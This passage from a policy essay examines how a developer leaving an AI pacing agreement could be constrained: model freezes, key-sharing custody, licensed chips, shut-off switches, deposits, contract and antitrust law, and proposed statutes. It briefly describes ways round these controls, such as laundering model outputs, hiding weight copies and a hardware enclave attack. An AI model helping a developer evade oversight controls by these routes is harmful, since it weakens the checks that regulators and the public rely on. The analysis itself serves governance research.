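The freeze should therefore forbid Cedar from training on the model's outputs, including answers bought from others. The auditor could check the data for each new training run for text that the frozen model had probably written. This would catch a careless violation, but Cedar could have a contractor collect the answers, rewrite them and sell them back as human work. Some of the model's text would also reach the public internet, where any developer might collect it by accident, so a rule against knowing or large-scale copying would be more realistic than a total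 ban.

The frozen model could also help build its successor by writing training code, choosing data, proposing experiments or grading a new model's answers. Anthropic's trial rule of waiting 14 days before using a new model for such research addresses the same problem over a much shorter period. The auditor could check records of how Cedar's research teams used the model, but Cedar could easily describe this use as ordinary programming.

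A frozen model can also become more capable without further training. Scher and colleagues want officials to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better. Cedar could also give its model better tools or more time to work without changing the weights. The continuing tests should therefore cover the whole product that customers use.

Freezing the old model for another two years would do little if Cedar could cheaply replace it. At the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, Cedar could train a model as good as its month-9 model from scratch in month 18 with about 44% of the original computation.

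### A draft treaty that takes away the chips

Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues goes further than a return right or a freeze. It would leave a departing state without the hardware to train or run dangerous AI systems, including hardware it already owned when it joined.

The treaty has no end date. During its 12-month notice period, a departing state must deal with:

- every chip cluster above the treaty's limit of 16 H100s;
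- other assets that could help it build superintelligence, such as equipment for making advanced chips.

The state must either send these out of its territory to a place that the executive council approves, or disable them permanently. Inspectors supervise the process.

After leaving, the state can also still face the sanctions and force that members may use to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The forceful measures, which the draft calls protective actions, include sabotage and the seizure of chips. Members need credible evidence before taking these actions, which must be necessary and proportionate and must end once members have verified that the threat is gone. The other members promise not to retaliate.

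Under this approach, inspectors don't have to work out which chips or discoveries came from membership, because the rule depends only on what the state could do with them. Article XV also doesn't rely on erasing knowledge. Its specific removal duty leaves researchers, and apparently model weights, in place, but the state loses the means to use them at scale.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawal is hard to prevent in practice, as North Korea showed. They also discuss the risk that a country could use its existing chips to build superintelligence before others could respond. Rebuilding might take a decade or more if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, but their draft treaty keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. They hope that strong inspections and a willingness to enforce the treaty will be enough. They mention tougher safeguards,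 such as remote locks on chips or storage in third countries, but leave them out of the draft.

The 12 months of cooperation are another weak point. A state that has decided to race could refuse to surrender its chips, and the other members would have to choose between accepting the refusal and using force. If the United States or China left, it would have to place its best AI hardware under arrangements its main rival had approved, and it is hard to imagine either government doing this. Article XV might work better against a smaller state that both were willing to confront.

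Removing large clusters would also become less effective over time. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, 16 chips could do as much after two years as 144 can today. The draft's ban on research that makes AI more efficient is meant to prevent this. Members could take protective actions against a former member that resumed such research, but a small research group is much harder to find than a data centre.

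A company version would be even harsher, because Cedar needs its chips to serve customers and giving them all up would probably close the business. No developer would sign an agreement with that penalty for leaving. Alder and Birch also have no equivalent of the treaty's power to use force. Only a government could impose such a rule, and it could do so through ordinary law without Cedar's agreement. Finke instead relies on notice when he discusses withdrawal, and he leaves open how members should treat an exit they consider illegitimate.

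### The four terms applied to Cedar

No single term suits everything Cedar has when it leaves. The table shows one possible combination of terms for its exit at the end of month 12.

| What Cedar has | Exit term | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The month-9 model | Freeze, then continuing duties | Cedar runs it unchanged until month 18, then may develop it but must keep testing and reporting | Cedar can copy its outputs |
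| Any model trained above the cap | Deletion | Cedar destroys all copies and signs a sworn statement | Cedar can hide a copy or rebuild the model |
| Code and written training methods | Return for the others' material | Cedar gives back or deletes what Alder and Birch supplied and keeps its own work | Cedar may have mixed the two |
| Incident reports and test results | Return, with continuing confidentiality | Cedar gives back the documents and may not publish or sell what they contain | Staff remember the contents |
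| Staff knowledge | Continuing confidentiality | Staff may use general skills but not the others' secrets | Alder and Birch can rarely prove misuse |
| Chips and data centres | None | Cedar keeps them | Cedar can start a larger run at once |
| Public trust | Continuing duty to be accurate | Cedar tells customers it has left and stops advertising its membership | Existing contracts continue |
| Legal benefits of membership | None of the four | The benefits end on exit | Cedar keeps what it gained earlier |

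The largest gap in the freeze is that it doesn't cover the chips. It covers the month-9 model, but Cedar could start training a larger model from scratch on the day it leaves. Keeping the cap in force until month 18 would prevent this, but Cedar would then have left in name only. The freeze is a compromise that lets Cedar train without limits but stops it from using its best model to help for six months.

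Nobody knows how much six months without that help would slow Cedar down. The effect would be small if its engineers did most of the research themselves, but the freeze could remove much of the advantage of leaving early if the month-9 model wrote most of the code and ran many of the experiments. The freeze would become more valuable as developers automated more of their research, but violations would become harder to distinguish from everyday work.

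The table treats a lawful model differently from a forbidden one. If Cedar had to delete both, it would have less reason to respect the cap and might instead train the largest model it could, hoping the auditor would miss it.

### Whether Cedar should keep safety methods

Cedar's model contains Birch's protection against weapons requests that users split into harmless-looking steps. A strict return term would require Cedar to remove it.

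The case for letting Cedar keep the safeguard is that removing it to punish Cedar for leaving would endanger people outside the agreement. Cedar will train stronger models after it leaves, and if one of them helps someone with a weapon because the safeguard is missing, the harm will be the same whichever developer invented it. Cedar's staff would also remember how the safeguard worked, so the rule might only delay its return, which everyone should want.

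An exemption would also make reporting easier. If Cedar had to stop using every protection it learned from others after leaving, it would have a reason to hide where its safeguards came from. It could even refuse to read Birch's reports while it was a member, so that nobody could later claim Cedar's work.

One argument against an exemption is that membership is less valuable if Cedar can leave with everyone's safety methods, so Birch may share less while the agreement is in force. That could harm all three developers' models, not only Cedar's. Another is that good safeguards help Cedar sell a powerful model to cautious customers and may let it release the model sooner. Since safety work often improves the product too, Cedar would try to fit as much as possible under the exemption.

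The invented payoffs from the exit inequality give a rough idea of how exempting safety methods would affect Cedar's incentive to leave. In the open-ended agreement, Cedar would stay if leaving let it keep no more than about 58% of the value of its retained capabilities. If safety methods made up 20% of that value and the other terms took away the rest, Cedar would still stay with the exemption in place. With only six months left in the 18-month agreement, however, the limit would be about 11%, and the same exemption would make leaving worthwhile. These figures ignore the harm that people outside the companies would suffer from a less safe model.

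Nuclear security offers a partial parallel. After 2001, the United States reportedly spent nearly $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, although Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American officials thought a theft would be worse than the awkward message this help sent to other countries. But they did not treat everything related to safety as harmless, and they reportedly held back advanced locking technology, partly because of legal limits on sharing it.

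On balance, Cedar should keep safety methods, but the exemption should be narrow. Developers could mark a method as exempt when they share it, and the auditor could reject the label if the method mainly improved performance. Filters, refusal-training examples and fixes for known attacks would usually qualify, but a method for training much larger models would not, even if Alder had discovered it during safety research.

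Cedar would have to use exempt methods only for protection and keep the details of rivals' weaknesses secret. In return for keeping Birch's fix, Cedar should also have to warn Birch if it later found a way around the fix. Under the survival clause, that duty could bind Cedar for as long as it used the fix.

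## Making exit terms hold

Most of Cedar's exit terms depend on its cooperation. It has to delete files, return documents and keep sending reports to companies it has just left. Alder and Birch would be in a stronger position if someone else already held something Cedar needed, such as a key, a permission or a large sum of money. No developer appears to have accepted such an arrangement in a safety agreement.

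### Sharing the key to a model

Putting a copy of the month-9 model in a bank vault would achieve nothing by itself, because Cedar would still have its own copies. Custody is useful only if Cedar stores every copy in encrypted form and Cedar can't on its own decrypt any of them.

Cedar, the auditor and a bank could each hold one share of the key. To split the key, a computer draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value, then gives each holder one point on the line. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the key, but one point is not enough. (Real systems use a version in modular arithmetic, in which a single point gives no information at all.) The arrangement could work as follows:

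1. Cedar trains the model on chips with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The weights leave this area only in encrypted form.
2. Before a server loads the model, it proves to the auditor which program it is about to run. If the auditor approves, it and Cedar supply their shares, and the chip rebuilds the key inside the protected area. The server has to ask again every day.
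3. When Cedar leaves, the auditor and the bank release their shares only for a program that answers customers' questions and cannot train the model. This enforces a freeze.
4. If Cedar has to delete the model, the auditor and the bank destroy their shares. Every encrypted copy becomes useless, including any that Cedar has hidden.

The last step would solve the problem of hidden copies, which weakens ordinary deletion orders. But it works only if Cedar never had an unencrypted copy, so the protection has to start on the first day of training. The auditor would also have to approve the programs Cedar's researchers use on the model, which the researchers may change many times a day.

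Nvidia already sells chips with protected areas. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected that countries could soon use basic versions to test each other's models without seeing the weights. They doubted that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD server processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which Cedar has, so the auditor would also need seals and cameras in Cedar's data centres.

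The auditor and the bank could abuse their shares of the key. Together they hold enough to rebuild it, so neither should have access to the encrypted files. The auditor could also withhold its share during a fee dispute while a hospital waits for the model to be restored.

### Chips that need permission to run

A second arrangement controls Cedar's chips instead of one model. ARIA, a British research-funding agency, commissioned a three-part study of the idea. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is the first part. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) is the second and covers the hardware. The main components are a "guarantee processor", which applies agreed rules to an AI chip, and a secure enclosure, which protects the processor and the chip from tampering. Manufacturers could build these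 into new chips, or owners could add them to existing ones.

According to Scher and Thiergart, such a processor could save snapshots of a chip's memory or control which other chips it may exchange data with. The enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. A pacing agreement could use this hardware to issue renewable licences:

1. Each month, three approvers receive the auditor's report on Cedar. They might be a technical agency, a court-appointed trustee and the auditor itself.
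2. If at least two approve, they sign a digital licence for the next 30 days. It limits how many chips may work together, which makes a very large training run impractical.
3. Each guarantee processor checks the signatures and the date.
4. When Cedar leaves, the approvers stop signing. Within 30 days, its chips can run existing models but can no longer join large training runs.

The number of signatures required matters a good deal. Suppose each approver independently misses 1% of its monthly deadlines for reasons such as illness or software faults. If Cedar needs all three signatures, the chance of at least one wrongful stop in an 18-month agreement is about 42%. If any two are enough, the chance falls to about 0.5%, but Cedar could then keep its chips running after exit by winning over two approvers instead of three. Alder and Birch shouldn't be approvers, since they would profit from a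 stop.

The technology is not ready. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips, but they thought most of the verification methods they studied would need years of research. In 2026, IFP, a Washington think tank, was still recommending that the government and industry create testbeds for such hardware and build a first fully verifiable data centre. An 18-month agreement signed now might well end before Cedar had any licensed chips.

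A flaw in the guarantee processor could also shut down thousands of chips at once or let Cedar forge its own licences. Cedar could instead train on unlicensed chips elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart worry about distributed training, in which a developer splits one large run across several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. The approvers would therefore need a reliable record of who had bought chips, as well as control over the chips they knew about.

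### Shut-off devices and foreign data centres

With a mutual shut-off device, each developer can cut the power to the others' data centres. If Cedar leaves and starts a forbidden run, Alder can shut it down. Unlike under a licence, Cedar's chips keep working until somebody acts, so an approver's missed deadline does no harm. But Alder must be willing to use the device, knowing that Cedar can cut Alder's power too.

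Data centres already have remotely controlled circuit breakers, so the agreement would only need to give another party control of them. Keeping that control would be harder, because Cedar owns the building and could rewire it in an afternoon. Inspectors would have to guard the equipment, but Cedar could expel them on the day it left the agreement.

The risk of abuse is severe. Alder could black out Cedar on the morning of a product launch and blame a false alarm. A hacker who got into the system could stop all three companies. The agreement could require the auditor and a judge to act together, with 24 hours' warning for hospitals and other essential customers, but then a rival could carry out its threat only through a slow legal procedure. Rival companies probably couldn't use this arrangement safely. It makes a little more sense between governments that already live with the threat of mutual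 destruction, though each would worry that the other might use the switch at the start of a war.

Placing the chips in a third country gives control to a party with less to gain from using that control. For example, Cedar would own a data centre in Norway, and the Norwegian government would control the site. If Cedar left the agreement, Norway would disconnect the chips under a law it had passed when it agreed to host them. This needs no new chip technology, but it requires building a data centre. The fastest build in Finke's account took about four months, and a new site abroad would probably take longer.

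Iran's nuclear programme shows why it matters what is stored abroad. In December 2015, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia under its agreement with six world powers. It kept some of its centrifuges and all of its know-how. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran built up a new stock of uranium at home. Model weights are like the uranium, since Cedar can make more of them if it keeps its chips. Storing the chips abroad would therefore restrict Cedar more than storing the weights there.

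Cedar would still try to copy its models home before leaving. Scher and Thiergart discuss limiting how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips. For instance, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The link would carry text to customers but would be too slow for distributed training. They think such a limit needs only minor changes to existing technology. It would also slow the theft of weights, though perhaps not enough. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 31 days to copy over a link of 3 megabits per second.

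The host country could abuse its position too. It might seize the chips, demand a share of the profits or disconnect Cedar under pressure from a larger neighbour. The US government might also refuse to let its leading developers move their best hardware abroad, whatever the developers thought.

### A deposit that Cedar loses

A deposit is the easiest of these arrangements to set up. When Cedar signs, it pays money to an escrow agent (a neutral party, usually a bank, that holds money for others). If Cedar stays until month 18, it gets the money back with interest. If it leaves early, the agent pays the money out once the auditor has certified the exit and an arbitrator has heard any objection. Banks routinely provide this service for company takeovers.

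The deposit would have to be large. With the invented payoffs used earlier, Cedar gets 17.2 from leaving and 1.9 from staying, so the deposit must exceed 15.3 to keep Cedar in the 18-month agreement after month 12. That is about twice what an open-ended agreement would need.

Depositing the money costs less than losing it. If Cedar deposits $5 billion in government bonds that pay 4%, but could have earned 15% by investing in its own business, the deposit costs it $550 million a year in lost returns. Anthropic could afford that after its stock-market listing, but a smaller developer might not.

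The agreement also has to specify who gets the money. If it goes to Alder and Birch, they have a reason to provoke Cedar into leaving or to accuse it of having left. Paying the money into a fund for safety research would remove that incentive, but it could also make the forfeit harder to defend in court.

### When a pledge becomes a contract

A deposit, or a duty to hand over a share of a key, needs a contract to be enforceable. In US law, a contract generally requires an offer, acceptance, reasonably definite terms and consideration, which is something each side gives in exchange for what it gets. A public pledge usually lacks definite terms and consideration. If a developer publicly promises "robust" safety controls, a judge would struggle to say what it had promised, and the developer receives nothing specific in return.

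Making exit too easy can leave an agreement unenforceable. A promise that a company may abandon whenever it likes generally doesn't count as consideration, because the company has not committed itself to anything. If Cedar could leave without notice, Alder might have no enforceable contract with Cedar even before Cedar left. A short notice period usually fixes this, because it binds Cedar for at least that long.

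Someone who relied on a promise can sometimes enforce it without a full contract. If Cedar assured Alder in writing that it would not train a larger model before June, and Alder cancelled its own run as a result, Alder could ask a court to enforce the promise to prevent an injustice. Alder would have to show that the promise was clear and that relying on it was reasonable. A press release about shared values would probably not be enough.

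Alder and Birch could sue over a contract among the three developers, and so could the auditor if it had signed, but members of the public usually could not. A court lets an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give that outsider a right under it. The court would probably treat the public's greater safety as a side effect of the contract. Negotiators could deal with this by writing into the contract a right for a state attorney general or a charity to sue.

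If Alder sued without a forfeit clause, it would have to prove its loss by showing how many customers it had lost because Cedar left, which is nearly as hard as the attribution problem. The parties can avoid this by agreeing on a sum beforehand, but US courts will enforce the sum only if it was a reasonable estimate of the loss. A sum so large that its purpose is to punish or frighten is an unenforceable penalty.

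Suppose Alder and Birch each expect to lose $300 million a month in sales for six months if Cedar leaves early. Their combined loss would be $3.6 billion, so a $4 billion forfeit would be fairly easy to defend, especially if the parties wrote down the calculation when they signed. A $20 billion forfeit would probably be unenforceable, even if no smaller amount would keep Cedar from leaving. The worst harm from Cedar's exit might also fall on people who didn't sign the agreement, and their losses would be hard to include in an estimate of what Alder and Birch would lose.

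English law is more flexible. Since a 2015 Supreme Court decision, English courts have asked whether a sum is out of all proportion to a party's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. Preventing a dangerous race might count as a legitimate interest. Developers could choose English law for their agreement, though no court has decided whether this argument works for AI safety.

### Testing the accord against foreign-investment rules

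The US government already makes companies sign agreements that are hard to leave. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national-security risks and can require a mitigation agreement before approving one. By law, such an agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Connor Martin, a former deputy director of CFIUS at the Treasury, applied this standard to the White House accord in *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published two days after the signing.

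To be effective, the accord would have to change what companies do. Martin argues that it doesn't, because it leaves their commercial incentives alone. A company will move money from capability to safety only if the next dollar spent on safety earns as much as one spent on capability. He notes that Anthropic made an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025. His argument somewhat understates what companies do without compulsion, since Anthropic later delayed its next model, though not because of the accord.

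The accord is also hard to verify. Martin says a government lawyer would immediately strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded that way. The signatories use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and set standards. The December deadlines made the accord slightly easier to verify.

An external auditor could in principle monitor each company, but The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord names no federal agency to supervise compliance and sets no detailed standards for what auditors must test.

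The accord differs most from a CFIUS agreement in enforcement. CFIUS disclosed in 2024 that it had fined T-Mobile $60 million for breaching its mitigation agreement. If a company deliberately commits a serious breach, the committee can reopen its review, and the president can ultimately order the company to sell what it bought. The risk of losing the asset is close to a limit on retention, and it works because the company needed permission to acquire the asset. AI developers need no such permission to train a model, so the government has nothing similar to withdraw.

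### The antitrust obstacle

US courts might refuse to enforce a contract between Alder, Birch and Cedar, even if its terms were clear and the forfeit carefully calculated. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts don't enforce contracts that break it. Felstead's warning about formal agreements to pause applies even more strongly to exit terms, because a payment for leaving a cap on training would look to a judge like the penalty a cartel imposes on members that sell more than their quota.

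Good intentions are not much of a defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous construction. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe and said, in effect, that such arguments should be made to Congress.

There is also a precedent about slowing research. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without a trial. The alleged agreement slowed safety technology, whereas a pacing agreement is meant to give safety technology time to catch up. The difference matters morally, but a court following the 1978 decision might give it little weight.

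Joint testing and warnings about attacks are easier to defend because they don't limit how much any developer produces. Courts normally weigh the benefits of such cooperation against its harm to competition. Alder and Birch could probably share information about dangerous capabilities without much legal trouble if they didn't also share prices or release dates.

### The consumers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed an antitrust class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in federal court in northern California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports their allegation that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and damages of three times their proven losses. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes paid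 subscribers as the people allegedly harmed.

The complaint relies on public statements and contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. According to the plaintiffs, the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's September essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

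They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. That is probably sensible, because after the 1978 decision they can accept that the concerns are sincere and still argue that the agreement was illegal.

The companies' best answer is that agreeing with an essay is different from agreeing to do what it proposes. Berkowitz quotes public responses from 12 September, in which Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details needed working through. To get past an early motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs have to describe facts that make a real agreement plausible. Lehane's statement helps them more than the posts do, but talks about safety need not include a promise to slow down. The plaintiffs also have to prove that subscribers received a worse product than they would otherwise have had, which requires the same kind of guess about what would have happened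 that makes attribution so difficult. As of 21 September, three days after the filing, the court had not ruled on any of these questions.

Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can give companies a reason to leave. In a conspiracy case, a company can generally limit its liability for what the others do later if it clearly withdraws and tells them. The Justice Department also offers immunity from criminal prosecution to the first company that reports a cartel and meets its conditions. If Cedar's lawyers thought the pacing agreement was illegal, they would probably advise it to leave quickly and openly, before Alder did. Antitrust law would then give Cedar an incentive to leave, which the forfeit was supposed to discourage.

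### What an antitrust waiver could cover

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that the second step of Amodei's plan, in which companies in democratic countries coordinate, depends on a US antitrust exemption. An antitrust "waiver" could mean several kinds of protection for companies, some much stronger than others.

| Protection | Joint safety tests | A cap on each member's training | Private lawsuits |
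|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department letter saying it does not intend to sue | Yes | Only if the department is willing | Not prevented |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Yes, if the parties run them as joint research | Probably not | Not prevented, but damages are lower |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Possibly | Possibly, if national defence requires it | Members have a defence |
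| New act of Congress | Yes | Yes | Congress could prevent them |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is the most obvious law for joint safety work. Courts must weigh the benefits of a qualifying research venture before ruling that it violates antitrust law. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, rather than three times that amount. The venture must also report changes in membership, so there would be a record of Cedar's exit.

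However, the act generally excludes terms that restrict a member's other research, unless they are reasonably necessary to stop the misuse of confidential information from the venture. It could therefore protect a duty not to sell Birch's incident reports after leaving, but almost certainly not a limit on how large a model Cedar may train with its own chips. Most of the information-sharing in the pacing agreement would be protected, but its limits on the pace of AI development would not.

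A separate provision of the Defense Production Act lets competitors cooperate on national-defence needs through voluntary agreements that the government approves and supervises. Those that follow the approved plan have a defence against antitrust claims. FEMA, the US disaster agency, used the provision in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. Congress designed it to increase preparedness, so using it to slow a technology would be hard to justify unless the government found that uncontrolled AI development threatened national defence.

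Trump's signature on the accord does not fill the gap. Martin thinks it could plausibly signal that federal enforcers would tolerate cooperation on safety, but that signal would not cover private parties such as the four consumers in the *Buist* case. A new administration could also reverse the federal position, and the accord does not include a cap in any case.

### Replacing consent with law

Legislation would remove most of these problems, because a developer cannot withdraw from a statute by giving notice. Just Security, a law and policy journal, criticizes a Trump executive order that sets up government review of certain frontier models before release. Its objection is that the review is voluntary and cannot bind a developer that refuses.

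Amodei's first essay was mainly about what companies and governments could do together. He said some forms of coordination would need government support, and he wanted governments to make other frontier companies match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying he would start with voluntary standards because AI is advancing quickly and laws take time.

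By November, his emphasis had changed. Amodei still argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and the societies that govern them, but the second essay proposes principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets them out:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
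- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next frontier models, with an exception for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
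- Regulators would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but proposes no values for the thresholds.

He describes Anthropic's own measures, including the six-week delay, as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore end them at any time without breaking a promise, which fits his argument that self-regulation is insufficient. He still opposes a full stop, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

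Altman and Greg Brockman published a memo titled "People must remain in control of the future" on the same day as Amodei's second essay. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises its two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, though these can rise over time. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on how well people can monitor a model.

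OpenAI's argument is about competition. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models at what it calls a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the memo's acknowledgement that interpreting any shared standard will require some judgment. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked other developers to commit to never building superintelligence if that meant surrendering human control.

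UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) identifies the main gap in OpenAI's proposal, which doesn't explain the government's role or what happens to a company that breaks the rules. If Cedar decides that its model is easy enough to monitor and Alder disagrees, the proposal offers no way to settle the dispute. Amodei's plan would make exit much harder because it gives that decision to a regulator.

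### Whether such laws favour large companies

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has the sharpest objection to these proposals. In 2025 he accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to keep competitors out. When he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, he said that if they didn't, people would know they had made "just another bid for regulatory capture", Berkowitz reports.

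He has a point about costs. Suppose embedded evaluators, testing and legal work cost each developer $50 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but 10% for a challenger with $500 million. A waiting period could also hurt a challenger more if it was relying on its newest model to catch up. UA.News adds that a draft bill Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October, and that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state laws. Critics could reasonably ask how much say Anthropic had in writing the rules.

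Several features of Amodei's proposal weaken the objection. The proposal would apply only to frontier companies, states could set stricter rules, and companies that complied could still face civil lawsuits. Incumbents that wanted a comfortable law would normally ask for limits on state rules and protection from lawsuits. UA.News cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that real regulatory capture tends to happen slowly and out of public view, whereas the public is watching the AI debate closely.

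Sacks's test is also partly unfair. OpenAI and Anthropic did hold back some of their work in 2026, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and companies that slow down together may face another lawsuit like *Buist*. A company that wants to slow down could therefore also want a law. Still, Congress could reduce the risk of capture by funding the evaluators through a revenue-based fee and having an agency, not the leading companies, set the thresholds.

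### Whether a law would reach older models

A new law would not automatically take away what developers had already built. US courts presume that a statute does not attach new legal consequences to past conduct unless Congress clearly says so, and the Constitution forbids punishing someone for an act that was legal at the time. Congress couldn't pass a law in 2027 that made it a crime for Cedar to have trained its month-9 model in 2026.

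A law could regulate what Cedar does with the model afterwards. The EU's AI Act does this for general-purpose models, giving developers until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Amodei's proposal could also cover older models if it lets regulators block any dangerous internal use, regardless of the model's age. His waiting period would do less because it applies to new models. If Cedar had already spent a year using the month-9 model to develop a successor, a 90-day wait would come too late.

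An exemption for existing models would encourage developers to finish as many as possible before the law took effect. The debate in Congress would serve as a long notice period with no cap in force. A law that covered every model in use, with a short transition, would remove much of the benefit of rushing.

If the law made its model worthless, Cedar might argue that the government owed it compensation. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but courts often let the government ban a harmful use without paying. In 1887 the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value when the state banned alcohol. Cedar's claim would be stronger if the government seized the model for its own use, or ordered it deleted without good evidence that it was dangerous.

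A licensing law could require Cedar to get permission before using its know-how for another frontier training run, though no law could take that know-how back. Cedar could not escape the requirement by leaving an agreement with its rivals, but it could try to move its chips and staff to another country or persuade a later Congress to repeal the law.
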